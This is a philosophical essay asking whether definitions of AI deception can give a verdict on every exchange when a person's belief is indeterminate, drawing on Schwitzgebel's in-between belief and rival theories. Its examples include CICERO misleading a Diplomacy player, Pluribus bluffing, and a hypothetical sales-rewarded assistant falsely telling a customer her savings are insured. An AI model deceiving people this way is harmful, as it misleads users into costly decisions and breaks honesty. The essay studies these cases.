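# Indeterminate human belief and the definition of AI deception

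## What do definitions of AI deception assume about the person deceived?

AI deception occurs when an AI system misleads people or other AI systems and stands to gain from it. Researchers have reported it in game-playing programs and chatbots. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which CICERO, a program Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then told England that it would defend England against any such invasion.

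Most definitions of AI deception have a part about the machine and a part about the person, who must end up with a false belief. Most of the argument has been about the machine. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it will trade and deny it, and a researcher who looks only at outcomes will call that deceit, although nothing in the system selects the denial for its effect on anyone. The user's belief plays no part in the example. Smith and Chughtai (2025) likewise worry about mistaking a reflex for a strategy. They give the example of the stick insect, whose body causes false beliefs in observers without any strategy, and they take those false beliefs as given.

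A proposition is a claim that is either true or false, such as the claim that deposit insurance covers a certain savings product. A person believes a proposition, roughly, when they take it to be true, and belief in this sense is all or nothing. A credence is a degree of confidence, written as a number from 0 (certain that the proposition is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Someone with a credence of 0.5 in the insurance claim thinks it is as likely to be true as false.

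Suppose an AI assistant falsely tells a customer, Ana, that deposit insurance covers a savings product. Her credence that the product is insured rises from 0.5 to 0.7. When asked whether it is insured, she answers "yes". She then puts in only half of what she had planned and tells her brother to check first. To set aside questions about the assistant, assume that its training rewarded it for sales and that its internal states represent the product as uninsured. Did the assistant deceive Ana?

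A definition is belief-relative if its verdict depends on what Ana believes. It is crisp if it settles, for every possible exchange, whether deception occurred. A belief-relative definition can be crisp only if either there is always a fact about whether the person believes the proposition in question, or the definition adds a rule for cases of indeterminate belief, where there is no such fact. If there is a fact but nobody can find it out, the definition can still be crisp, even though it may be impossible to apply.

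People accept that most everyday definitions aren't crisp, but they demand crisp ones when they want to prove things. A security proof in cryptography shows that no attacker within stated limits can win, except with a very small probability, where winning means bringing about an exactly described outcome. If some attacks end with no fact about whether the attacker won, then "no attacker wins" is not yet a mathematical statement that can be proved. Katz and Lindell, in their textbook, call formal definitions of security "essential prerequisites" for designing or studying cryptographic systems, and Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, credits definitions with changing the field more than new algorithms or proofs did. Anyone who hoped to prove that an assistant never deceives its users would need an equally exact winning condition. Under a belief-relative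 definition of deception, whether that condition is met depends on what the user believes.

### The traditional definition

The clause about belief is much older than AI. James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) starts from the dictionary definition, that to deceive is to cause someone to believe what is false. That is too broad, since a white object that looks red in a certain light and a speaker who passes on an honest mistake would both count as deceiving people. The traditional definition adds conditions on the deceiver, who must cause the false belief intentionally and must know or believe that it is false. The only requirement on the person deceived is still that she comes to have a false belief.

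Mahon points out that "deceive", unlike "lie", is a success verb, meaning that an act counts as deceiving only if it achieves a particular result. If Sophie tells Nicole that she has no homework and Nicole does not believe her, Sophie has still lied, but she has not deceived Nicole. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, whom Mahon quotes, finds it very odd to think that whether a speaker lies could depend on the listener's credulity. Whether a speaker deceives does depend on it, so a definition of deception, unlike a definition of lying, requires a judgment about the listener's state of mind.

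Philosophers have proposed several amendments. Some drop the requirement that the deceiver believe the claim is false. On this view, a man who has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe deceives a woman if he convinces her that it is safe when it is dangerous. Others require that the false belief come from evidence the deceiver arranged, which excludes beliefs implanted by brain surgery. Another amendment counts causing someone to keep a false belief she would otherwise have given up. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan go further, counting making someone lose a true belief or preventing her from gaining one.

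None of these changes loosens the notion of belief, and the later ones rely on it more. To say that a deceiver made someone keep a belief, one must know what that person would have believed otherwise. To resist Chisholm and Feehan, as Mahon is inclined to do, one must separate ignorance from error. Mahon distinguishes not knowing that the capital of Estonia is Tallinn from mistakenly believing that it is Riga. That distinction is harder to apply outside the clear cases. Suppose a traveller leans towards Riga and would write "Riga" in a quiz, but would look it up before booking a flight. On the traditional definition, whether the person who nudged her towards Riga deceived her depends on whether she believes that the capital is Riga.

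### The clause in definitions of AI deception

Park and colleagues apply the clause to machines. Their working definition of deception by an AI system is behavior that "systematically causes others to form false beliefs" in the service of some outcome other than the truth. In a long appendix, they discuss whether AI systems have beliefs and goals of their own. They quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to believe a proposition is to be inclined to act in ways that would get you what you want if that proposition and your other beliefs were true. They also quote Jerry Fodor's more demanding theory, which requires inner states with meanings and causal powers. They apply these theories to the machine. About the user, they write only that the false beliefs AI systems cause are "easily observed".

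Their own examples make that doubtful. Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, bluffed human players into folding. A fold is easy to observe. But suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the program bets 900 more. The player must now pay 900 for a chance to win 1,000, so calling is profitable only if she wins more than about 47 percent of the time (900 divided by 1,900). She can sensibly fold while thinking it barely more likely than not that the program has the better hand. The bluff worked and moved her confidence in the wrong direction, but the fold does not reveal whether it gave her a false belief.

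This may not matter much for Park and colleagues' purpose, which is to catalogue risks. They describe their interest as "more behavioral than philosophical". A woman who wires money to a scammer because a cloned voice sounded like her son's has a false belief on any account of belief, and there are enough cases like hers to justify regulation. The word "systematically" also helps, because there can be a pattern even if a few instances are unclear. The phrase "easily observed" matters much only when someone wants a verdict on every exchange.

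Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, defines a capacity instead of an act. A system has the capacity to deceive only if it can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. The full wording, quoted in Thormann's *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, also covers the failure to acquire true beliefs, and it requires that the behavior occur *because* the false beliefs serve the system's goals. The victim's belief is therefore both an effect of the behavior and part of its explanation. Dung treats "goals" only as a useful way of predicting what a system will do, but the definition makes no similar allowance for the victim's beliefs. An advantage of defining a capacity is that one clear victim is enough to show that a system can deceive, however many unclear ones there are, though this doesn't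 help decide whether the system deceived Ana.

Thormann's definition replaces the machine's beliefs with "g-beliefs", states that combine with goal-like states to steer behavior and that even a thermostat can have. The first condition for strategic deception is that the system's behavior causes its target to g-believe something false, or keeps the target from g-believing the truth. Where the target is human, Thormann allows ordinary belief to take the place of g-belief. Thormann notes that there is no consensus on what it is for a human to believe something, but sets the problem aside, remarking that the rival schools can agree that humans have beliefs, "whatever that means". They could agree on that and still disagree about whether a particular person believes a particular proposition. This problem doesn't show up in Thormann's examples because Thormann stipulates what the user believes.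 In one, a chatbot insists that a seahorse emoji exists, links to a forum post, and "this convinces the user". Someone with a transcript of a real conversation can't stipulate that the user was convinced.

The same dependence appears in work with quite different aims. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, compares the person's beliefs with those she would endorse under better conditions, and *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) introduces a score for how far a listener's beliefs end up from the truth. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) is rare in acknowledging a difficulty. It restates a definition by Ward and colleagues, on which an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it observes the proposition to be true, and would act differently if it observed the proposition to be false.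 If the agent would act the same either way, its belief is "unidentifiable from its behavior". This leaves open whether the agent has a belief that can't be identified from its behavior or has no belief about the proposition.

### The survey's three conditions

*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the most formal of these definitions, adapted from biologists' work on animal signals. A signaler sends a signal to a receiver, who forms a belief, X, about the state of the world and then acts. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold.

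The first condition is that the receiver's action actually or potentially benefits the signaler. Ana's deposit meets this condition because even half a deposit counts as a sale. The condition concerns only her action and its results, and an auditor could check it from the bank's records.

Next, the action must be a rational response to X "under some bounded rationality or decision model". This requires there to be an X. Ana's half deposit would be a reasonable response to several candidates for X. She might be sure of the insurance and want some cash on hand, she might be fairly confident and hedging, or she might have no settled view and be waiting to hear from her brother. Because Chen and colleagues leave the decision model open, the condition excludes few candidates. Someone who has already attributed a belief to Ana can use the condition to test it, but the condition doesn't determine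 which belief to attribute.

The survey's third and last condition is that X is "objectively misaligned with the signaler's belief", and the survey adds that X need not be false. Its executive summary sets a different standard, describing signals that lead the receiver to form false beliefs, and its later discussion of borderline cases also refers to "objectively false beliefs". In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre that Mahon discusses, a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, thinks that his comrade Gris is hiding with his cousins but tells his guards that Gris is in the cemetery. By chance Gris is there, the guards find him, and Ibbieta goes free. Mahon concludes that Ibbieta lied but did not deceive the guards about where Gris was, because what they came to believe was true. By the survey's third condition he did deceive them, because their belief differed from his, they acted on it rationally, and he gained.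 The reverse happens if Ana's assistant has bad data and registers the product as insured. She and the assistant then share a falsehood, which meets the summary's standard but fails the third condition.

In Ana's case, the assistant's internal states match the facts, so the two standards give the same result. Both compare X with something else without specifying what X is. The definition also doesn't specify how much misalignment is enough. If X is a credence of 0.7 and the assistant's corresponding value is close to 0, the two are far apart, but they were already far apart when Ana's credence was 0.5, before the assistant had told her anything.

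Chen and colleagues regard the pathway from belief to action to gain as "measurable through controlled interventions". For example, an experimenter could show the statement about insurance to some customers, withhold it from others, and compare their deposits. This would measure the actions and gains directly, but the belief would still have to be inferred from them.

### Does Ana have a false belief?

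The case for saying so is easy to make. She said "yes", and nothing suggests she was insincere. The assistant's statement made her more confident of a false claim than of its denial.

Ana's other conduct is evidence against her believing that the product was insured. On Stalnaker's account, someone who believes that it is insured is disposed to act in ways that would serve her if it were. If it were insured, putting in the full sum would presumably have served Ana better than putting in half, and sending her brother to check would only have wasted his time.

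More detail about Ana could well settle whether she believes the product is insured. Perhaps she kept half the money back to mend her roof, in which case the smaller deposit has nothing to do with insurance, and perhaps she tells her brother to check everything. But more detail may also leave the question open. Suppose she halved the deposit because she was unsure about the insurance, she meant her "yes", and her confidence is exactly 0.7. It isn't obvious what further fact about her, if any, would make it true or false that she believes the product is insured.

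## When is there no clear answer to whether someone believes something?

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, argues in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) that even if we knew everything about a person, we would sometimes be unable to class her as either believing a proposition or failing to believe it. He calls this state in-between belief. His conclusion follows from dispositionalism, the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel in the ways typical of that belief.

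### Matching a stereotype

A disposition is a tendency to do something, or enter some state, under certain conditions. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water even when it is dry. Some dispositions come in clusters. A hot-tempered man is disposed to snap at small provocations, to stay angry long after a quarrel, and to get frustrated when he can't have his way. Schwitzgebel calls such a cluster a dispositional stereotype. He thinks being hot-tempered is just matching that stereotype, and that believing something is likewise just matching the stereotype for that belief.

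Schwitzgebel's standard example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who believes this will typically say so if asked, go to the fridge when she wants a beer, and offer one to a thirsty guest. These are behavioural dispositions. She will also conclude that there is beer in the house, which is a cognitive disposition. If she opens the fridge and finds no beer, she will feel surprised. This is a phenomenal disposition, meaning a disposition to have a certain conscious experience. Earlier dispositionalists mostly left experience out, because many of them hoped to replace talk about minds with talk about behaviour. Schwitzgebel doesn't share that hope, so he can include experience.

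A stereotype for believing that a savings product is insured might include saying "yes" when asked whether it is, depositing the full amount one had planned, and inferring that one would get the money back if the bank failed. It might also include staying calm when reading that the bank is in trouble, and being shocked to learn that the product wasn't covered. Ana fits this stereotype only partly, because she said "yes" but deposited half of what she had planned.

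No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for having a belief. Even a sincere inward "yes, that's so" isn't enough, since people sometimes assent to sentences they don't understand. A person with every disposition in the stereotype has the belief, and a person with none of them lacks it. In between, the more of them she has, and the more central they are, the more apt it is to say that she believes. Schwitzgebel sets no threshold for when this description becomes true. He leaves that to the judgment of whoever is describing her and expects it to vary with what they want to know.

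He gives the example of a child who has read that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure whether Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or American natives. If we want to know how she will do on a quiz about dates, we may say she believes it. In other conversations we wouldn't. Her state of mind is the same throughout, and only the usefulness of the description changes. Similarly, saying that Ana "believes it's insured" would be good enough for someone predicting her survey answers, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know whether she would stake her pension on it. Definitions of deception use the word "believes" without specifying which purpose matters.

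### Excuses

People often fail to do what their beliefs would typically lead them to do. Schwitzgebel imagines Joe, who knows there is beer in his fridge but is too stingy to offer it to a guest, or who keeps quiet because speaking would set off a bomb. A belief disposes someone to act in certain ways only "all else being equal". When all else isn't equal, as in both of Joe's cases, the person has an excuse, and the deviation doesn't count against the belief at all.

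If Joe denies having any beer, and he isn't lying, hasn't misheard and is under no pressure, then he has no excuse, and we would naturally conclude that he doesn't realise the beer is there. Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule separates excused deviations from unexcused ones. In practice, he thinks, people consider how much the person would also depart from the rest of the stereotype. A stingy man, for example, still thinks to himself that there is beer in the fridge, and he would offer it to someone he liked. People also consider how much the departure matters to whoever is describing the person. Excuses therefore range from clear to clearly inadequate, with doubtful ones in the middle, so it can be unclear whether someone matches a stereotype even when we know exactly what she would do.

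Excuses must also have limits. Otherwise, as Schwitzgebel points out in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), one could save any claim about what a person believes by excusing all contrary conduct. Needing to repair a roof would excuse Ana's half deposit, but doubting the insurance would not, because someone who fully believed in the insurance wouldn't doubt it.

### People who are in between

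Schwitzgebel's first paper on the subject, *In-Between Believing* (2001), gives three cases, which Rowbottom retells and criticises in *'In-Between Believing' and Degrees of Belief* (2007). In the first, Schwitzgebel recalls Konstantin, who lived across the hall from him in his first year at college. At the time, Schwitzgebel fully believed that Konstantin had a particular surname. By eighty, he will have forgotten Konstantin altogether. In between, he will remember the surname in some situations and not in others, and it seems odd to pick one moment at which the belief disappears.

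Roshini, a fourth-grade teacher, always gets the low prime numbers right when she lists them, and leaves out 1. But the definition of a prime that she sometimes gives doesn't exclude 1, and she would usually be happy to agree with that definition. During a church service, or when a child is born, Antonio feels certain that God is at work in the world. At other times he feels just as strongly that there is no God.

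The 2010 paper describes people whose sincere judgments conflict with how they live. Juliet, a white philosophy professor, has studied the research on race and intelligence. She is convinced that all races are equally intelligent and argues for this often and well. Yet on the first day of term the Black students never look bright to her. A good comment surprises her more from a Black student than from a white or Asian one, and the bias affects her grading. She may know all this about herself and want to change it. Kaipeng, persuaded by the Stoics, sincerely judges that death is not bad, but he trembles on the battlefield. Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, but he still drives to the bridge on each of the next two mornings.

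Schwitzgebel compares asking whether Juliet believes the races are equal to asking whether a computer is stable when it crashes only after printing. "Yes" will do for someone who wants to play games on a plane and "no" for someone who wants to print a dissertation, but a careful answer describes when the computer crashes.

Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler hold that Juliet does believe in equality, because beliefs are the states that respond to evidence and argument. They think her reactions to students come from something else, which Gendler calls "alief". David Hunter takes the opposite view of such cases. He ties belief to acting as if the proposition were true, so on his account Juliet would have a racist belief that she rejects.

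Schwitzgebel replies to Zimmerman and Gendler that habits often respond to evidence too. When he starts parking in a new lot, he soon sets off in the right direction without thinking. Considered judgments can also resist evidence, and he suspects that many liberals would be slow to give up their view of racial equality even given good evidence against it. Both habits and judgments are open to praise and blame, since we can admire how Juliet weighs the research and still criticise what she assumes about the student in front of her. He argues against Hunter that an account of Juliet's beliefs shouldn't leave out what she would defend in an argument.

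Neither proposal easily settles Ana's case, though either looks useful for defining deception because it makes one kind of evidence decisive. Juliet's conduct conflicts with her considered judgment because so much of it happens without reflection. Ana, however, halved her deposit after thinking about it, and she may have thought less before saying "yes". If beliefs are what govern a person's thoughtful responses, her answer and her deposit both count, and they still conflict. Hunter's test doesn't help much either, since depositing half is partly what someone would do if the product were insured.

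Schwitzgebel's conclusion should be borrowed with care, because it depends partly on his values. He writes that he doesn't think there is any factually correct metaphysics, only better and worse ways of conceptualizing the world given our values and the facts. His case for a broad concept of belief is partly moral. If judging sincerely were enough for believing, Juliet could too easily think herself free of racism. Schwitzgebel (2017) makes the same case at length in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, arguing that to believe something fully one must also "walk the walk". A regulator who wants to protect savers has other purposes and could reasonably choose a narrower concept, but she could not use the ordinary word and assume that it already has the narrower meaning.

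For readers who think every statement must be either true or false, Schwitzgebel also suggests counting "she believes it" as true only when she clearly does, and as false whenever she is in between. Juliet would then believe neither that the races are equal nor that they aren't. Under a belief-relative definition of deception, no victim who is in between would count as deceived. Schwitzgebel warns that the vagueness soon returns, since some people will be on the border between clearly believing and being in between.

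### Why a middling credence doesn't describe them

Someone who is simply unsure, with a credence of, say, 0.6, also does some of the things a believer does and not others. Schwitzgebel accepts that degrees of confidence account for some in-between cases, but not the ones that interest him most.

His best example is Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. Over lunch she criticizes a friend's parenting because the friend's daughter uses drugs, and sincerely denies that her own son does. When he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is afraid, accuses him, and doesn't believe his denials. In one mood she would tell her therapist that he smokes, and in another she would take it back. This differs from being unsure about an election or the toss of a die, where people are unsure in every situation, because Geraldine is confident in some situations that he doesn't smoke and confident in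 others that he does. If this is self-deception, as some would say, it is only partial, because she readily admits the truth under some conditions.

Schwitzgebel's more general reason is that people can fall short of the stereotype for a belief in many respects, whereas a credence varies along only one dimension. Ellen, a student of Spanish, will agree that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet in speech she correctly uses *anarquista* as masculine for a male anarchist. Another student might correctly say that some of these nouns can be masculine but get their gender wrong when speaking. Giving both students a credence of 0.6 would hide this difference.

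Ana's state of mind, as described so far, is easier to understand than Geraldine's. Her credence of 0.7 explains both the "yes" and the half deposit, though philosophers may disagree about whether such a credence is a belief. Suppose instead that Ana were harder to describe. Whenever she has the assistant's page open, she is certain that the product is insured, and she recommends it to a colleague without hesitating. When she reads about bank failures in the evening, she is equally certain that she could lose everything. This is the divided Ana, and the original is the uncertain Ana.

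The uncertain Ana and the divided Ana would bet differently. The uncertain Ana would pay up to about $70, at any time of day, for a ticket that pays $100 if the product is insured. The divided Ana would pay almost $100 while reading the assistant's page and almost nothing while reading the evening paper. If she spent 70 percent of her waking hours in the confident mood, her average credence would be about 0.7, but that number would not describe her credence at any particular time.

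### Could her confidence just be unstable?

Rowbottom thinks it could, and that Schwitzgebel gave up on degrees of belief too soon. He begins with the three cases from 2001, which he thinks have little in common. The case of Konstantin's surname may be about memory. Schwitzgebel's memory of the name could stay intact while his ability to retrieve it fades, and the belief could vanish at the moment when nothing could bring the name back. Rowbottom also argues that if failing to recall something in some situations makes a belief in-between, then all beliefs are in-between, because enough alcohol would always have made the young Schwitzgebel forget the name. In Rowbottom's view, Roshini simply has inconsistent beliefs, as very able people sometimes do. He considers Antonio's feelings poor evidence of how strongly Antonio believes anything, and cites Frank Ramsey's remark that no one feels strongly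 about what he takes for granted.

The point about drink is the weakest of these. In his 2002 paper, Schwitzgebel treats a general shutdown of the mind as an excuse, and being blind drunk is close to such a shutdown. The proposal about memory does give the belief a last moment, but it implies that the man still believes at seventy-nine that this was Konstantin's surname, provided some reminder, however unlikely, would bring it back.

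Rowbottom's main argument is that credences depend on context. He writes D(p, B) for someone's degree of belief in p given background information B, and observes that a person can consistently have D(p, B) = 0 and D(p, B1) = 1. If she has different information in different situations, her confidence will differ too, and no special state of in-between belief is needed to explain this. For her credence to go from 0 to 1, B1 must lack some of the information in B, just as the email drops out of Ben's mind on the way to work. Adding information to B would not be enough, because a proposition with probability 0 keeps that probability when one learns anything that had some chance of being true. New information alone could raise her credence from 0.1 to 0.9, though.

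But Antonio needn't learn or forget anything on his way into church. Rowbottom allows that a person's credence might change with mood alone. The credence would then be unstable, and perhaps irrational, but the person would still have one at each moment. Rowbottom suggests that in-between belief might simply be a credence that is highly sensitive to context.

The first of Schwitzgebel's two replies is that people keep their beliefs while thinking about other things. We should therefore be able to say something about Juliet's overall attitude to race and intelligence even while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about the subject, and we can't get that from a list of her passing credences. This reply isn't decisive, because a credence could persist until something changed it. Juliet would then still have her most recent credence while mowing the lawn.

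His other reply is stronger. When grading a Black student's essay on racial equality, Juliet might undervalue the essay while agreeing with its conclusion. Her responses would then conflict at a single moment, and her credence in equality can't be both high and low at once. Rowbottom could say that only one of the responses expresses her credence, but then he would have to explain which one, and Zimmerman and Gendler disagreed with Hunter on that question.

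Rowbottom's view gives a fairly clear result for the divided Ana. While the assistant's page was open, her credence in a falsehood was close to 1, which makes it a very strong candidate for a false belief. The traditional definition doesn't require a false belief to last any minimum time, so the assistant deceived her even if the belief was gone by the evening. Rowbottom's view doesn't help with the uncertain Ana, because her credence was 0.7 all along. Whether that is enough for belief is a separate problem about degrees of confidence.

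### Are there stereotypes to match?

Rowbottom also objects to the theory itself. Gilbert Ryle, whose 1949 work inspired Schwitzgebel's, wrote that someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will tell himself and others so, skate warily, shudder, and warn other skaters. Rowbottom imagines a man who skates warily and shudders but warns no one, because he wants to see somebody fall through. The man is sure that the ice is thin, and his certainty seems to be a fact underlying his mixed dispositions. Schwitzgebel answers that malice excuses the man's silence, which comes from what he wants and is no evidence that he doubts the ice is thin.

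Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, think that excuses of this sort can't save the theory, because what someone does because of a belief always depends on what else she believes and wants. Most people who thought a cup held hemlock wouldn't drink it, but Socrates knew what was in his and drank it. There is no typical reaction to believing that it is 6.30 a.m., since one person gets up to catch a train and another goes back to sleep. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena doesn't incline most people to do anything, except perhaps to say so in a quiz. On their view, most beliefs, unlike a hot temper, don't show themselves in characteristic ways. The example of the beer in the fridge works only because so many people like beer and share customs about offering it to guests. They compare defining a belief by its effects to defining the distance between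 two towns by travel times by different kinds of transport.

Schwitzgebel had answered an older version of this argument, due to Roderick Chisholm. A man who believes that his aunt's train arrives in 25 minutes will go to the station only if he wants to meet her and knows the way. Schwitzgebel grants this, but says that he can include the man's other beliefs and wants in the stereotype because he isn't trying to get rid of mental vocabulary. Moore and Botterill still object that the stereotype for believing "it is 6.30 a.m." would need a clause for every possible set of wants and circumstances, and so would no longer be much of a stereotype.

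They seem to me to have a real difficulty for dispositionalism as a theory of what belief *is*.

The objection is less effective against the claim that people can be in between believing something and not believing it. Savers who ask about deposit insurance mostly want to avoid losing their money, so for them the belief has a fairly definite set of typical effects. And a person's conduct can be mixed evidence about her beliefs whether it makes up those beliefs or only results from them. Moore and Botterill would need an alternative theory that gives a yes-or-no answer in every case.

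In *Lack of Attitude*, Tim Crane and Katalin Farkas (2026) treat statements about what people believe as useful models of their unconscious dispositions, and deny that these statements describe robust, enduring states. They would therefore not expect to find a clear answer to whether someone believes something.

### Two stored beliefs

The main alternative to dispositionalism is representationalism, the view that to believe something is to have a mental representation of it stored and used in the right way. Its defenders include Jerry Fodor and, more recently, Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum. They often picture a "belief box" in the mind that contains a sentence for each thing the person believes. Schwitzgebel argues against a strict version of the view, which he describes in a blog post, *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025). In this version, a representation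 is either present or absent, with only brief or rare exceptions, so there is almost always a fact about whether Ana has the belief, though perhaps nobody can discover it.

Representationalists can explain mixed conduct without giving this up. Moore and Botterill borrow Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's distinction between failing to store information and failing to retrieve it. Konstantin's surname is still stored long after it has become hard to retrieve. Moore and Botterill think Antonio holds two contradictory beliefs, one more prominent in church and the other in the seminar room. They suggest that Ben and Juliet each have a conscious belief that conflicts with information in a part of the mind consciousness can't directly access. They think representationalism has the advantage of distinguishing cases that Schwitzgebel groups together.

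Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum rely more on contradictory beliefs. They think people keep their beliefs in separate stores, whose contents can conflict. On this view, Geraldine fully believes that her son smokes marijuana and also fully believes that he doesn't, even while she is at work and thinking about neither.

Schwitzgebel finds this more confusing than helpful. If someone told him that a computer was both reliable and unreliable, he would want to know when it crashed, and once he knew that, the original statement would add nothing. On his own theory, people generally cannot hold flatly contradictory beliefs, because no one can closely match the stereotypes for believing a proposition and for believing its denial at the same time. He admits that this argument may be circular. His better argument is that even representationalists think belief requires more than a stored representation. The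 early stages of vision contain representations that nobody believes. A representation counts as a belief only if it is integrated with the rest of the person's thinking. If two conflicting representations are each only partly integrated, the person may be in between believing and not believing.

Representationalists answer that a second stored belief helps explain why someone is divided. If Geraldine has two representations in different stores, we can ask what brings each into use and why learning more about one doesn't correct the other. A list of her dispositions describes the division but doesn't explain it. This is a good reason to look for such stores, and experiments on divided belief provide evidence about whether people have them. But this argument doesn't show that everyone whose behavior is mixed has two complete beliefs.

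Suppose Ana's beliefs are divided between separate stores. One contains "the product is insured", which the assistant put there, and another contains "the product is not insured", which she got from a newspaper. She then has a false belief and a true belief about the same thing, so what she believes is determinate. On the traditional definition, the assistant deceived her, even though she also believes the truth. But the assistant did not meet the part of Chisholm and Feehan's definition that concerns making someone *lose* a true belief, since she never lost hers.

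Chen and colleagues' requirement that her action be a rational response to the belief raises a further problem. A full deposit would be a rational response to the false belief, and no deposit would be a rational response to the true one, but a half deposit is not a very rational response to either. An investigator would have to find out which representation produced the half deposit. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel (2023) doubts that such questions have answers, and calls this the Problem of Causal Specification.

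His blog post discusses another difficulty, the Problem of Tacit Belief. Cynthia knows that there are a few beers in her fridge. She presumably also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on without end, and she can't have stored a separate representation for each. Some representationalists therefore distinguish core beliefs, which people store, from tacit ones, which they could quickly derive from what they store. But people can quickly derive many things they don't yet believe. Anyone who knows that a number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3 can work out that 112 is not. Schwitzgebel thinks that until they do, most people are only disposed to believe it.

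This matters for deception because a speaker can leave the listener to make the final inference. Suppose the assistant falsely tells Ana that every product on a certain page is insured, and she has seen this product there but hasn't yet connected the two facts. She already has a false belief about the product if quick derivability is enough for belief, but not if storage is required. If she also held contradictory beliefs, the quick derivability view could imply that she believes everything, since in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. Separate stores would help, provided that the contradictory representations are never used in the same inference.

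The uncertain Ana is a simpler case. She might have stored "the product is insured" with moderate confidence, or she might have stored "the assistant says the product is insured", which is true and could also lead her to say "yes", deposit half and have her brother check. On the strict view, there is a fact about which of the two she stored. A definition of deception that relied on that fact could be precise, even if no one could tell from a transcript and a bank statement whether it applied to her.

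Moore and Botterill, who don't hold the strict view, warn that having a representation doesn't settle what a person really believes. A representation may influence her every day or once in a lifetime, and it may affect all of her thinking or only a small part. They see no need for a rule about how much influence makes a belief, and they accept some vagueness about what people really believe. So even if a scan of Ana's brain turned up the sentence "the product is insured", they could decline to say whether she believes it.

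## Can rival accounts of what a person believes fit her equally well?

Interpretivism is the view that a person's beliefs are those included in the best overall interpretation of her conduct. An interpretivist looks for the set of beliefs and desires that makes most sense of everything Ana says and does, rather than for a sentence stored in her brain or a match with the stereotype for a single belief. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, the best-known defenders of this approach, both accept that two interpretations of the same person can be equally good. If Ana's two best interpretations are equally good but only one includes the belief that the savings product is insured, there is no fact about whether she believes it, because interpretivists recognise nothing beyond the best interpretation that could decide the matter.

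When two interpretations of a person fit her equally well, each gives a plain answer about whether she believes something, and the answers conflict. This differs from in-between belief, because Schwitzgebel's Juliet fits no stereotype well enough for a plain "yes" or "no".

### Understanding a stranger

Davidson asks how an interpreter could understand a speaker without already knowing a word of his language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains Davidson's answer with an example from W. V. Quine. A rabbit runs past and the speaker shouts "Gavagai!" After a few such episodes, the interpreter can tell that he holds this sentence true when rabbits are nearby. But he holds it true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes about his surroundings. She knows neither the meaning nor the belief, though she could work out either one if she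 knew the other.

She starts by assuming that the speaker's thinking is mostly consistent and that he believes roughly what she would believe in his place. Philosophers call these assumptions the principle of charity. She would believe that a rabbit had gone by, so she supposes that he does too, and takes "Gavagai!" to mean that there is a rabbit. Charity allows for the speaker's mistakes. If what she knows about him makes a false belief more reasonable for him than a true one, she should attribute the false one.

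Davidson thinks the same thing happens between people who share a language. Suppose Ana has only a loose grasp of the word "insured". One interpreter gives the word its usual meaning and concludes from her "yes" that she has a false belief about deposit insurance. Another thinks she means that the bank would make good any loss, and so credits her with a belief that may be true. A further question, such as who would pay if the bank failed, would probably settle which interpretation is right. But her answer would also need interpreting, and Davidson holds that several mutually inconsistent theories of a speaker may fit all the evidence equally well.

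He doesn't find this alarming. He compares rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature without disagreeing about how warm it is. In his view, what is real is the structure that all the good interpretations share. This would reassure someone defining deception if the good interpretations always agreed about whether the person had a false belief, as both scales agree about whether one day is warmer than another. If they don't agree, "Ana has a false belief" is like "it is over 30 degrees outside", which is neither true nor false until someone names a scale.

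### Brown and Jones

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) bases his account of belief on prediction. To predict what someone will do, we treat her as a rational agent, work out what she ought to believe and want given her situation, and expect her to act accordingly. For Dennett, believing a proposition is just a matter of its appearing in the most predictive interpretation of this kind. We start by crediting people with the truths that matter to them and that they have had a chance to learn, so a false belief needs a special explanation. Dennett's first example is a man who believes something false because he believes, correctly, that Jones told him so, that Jones is clever, and that Jones didn't mean to deceive him. Ana's history is much like this, which is a reason to attribute the false belief to her, but her half deposit and her message to her brother are reasons not to.

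Dennett would also treat her "yes" with caution. He thinks conversation often makes people state things more precisely than they think them, and gives the example of a customer who orders baked beans and is asked how many. A yes-or-no question about insurance may likewise draw a definite answer from someone with no definite view. *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs* (Brons, 2019) develops Dennett's ideas into the view that a report of a belief only describes the belief, without specifying its content.

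Ten years later, in *Real Patterns*, Dennett explained how two interpretations could fit equally well. He imagines two people betting on the next item in a series that follows a pattern with some random errors. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects to be wrong fairly often. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as error, so he is wrong less often, but his calculations are laborious and he places fewer bets. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no ground for saying that only one of them has found the real pattern.

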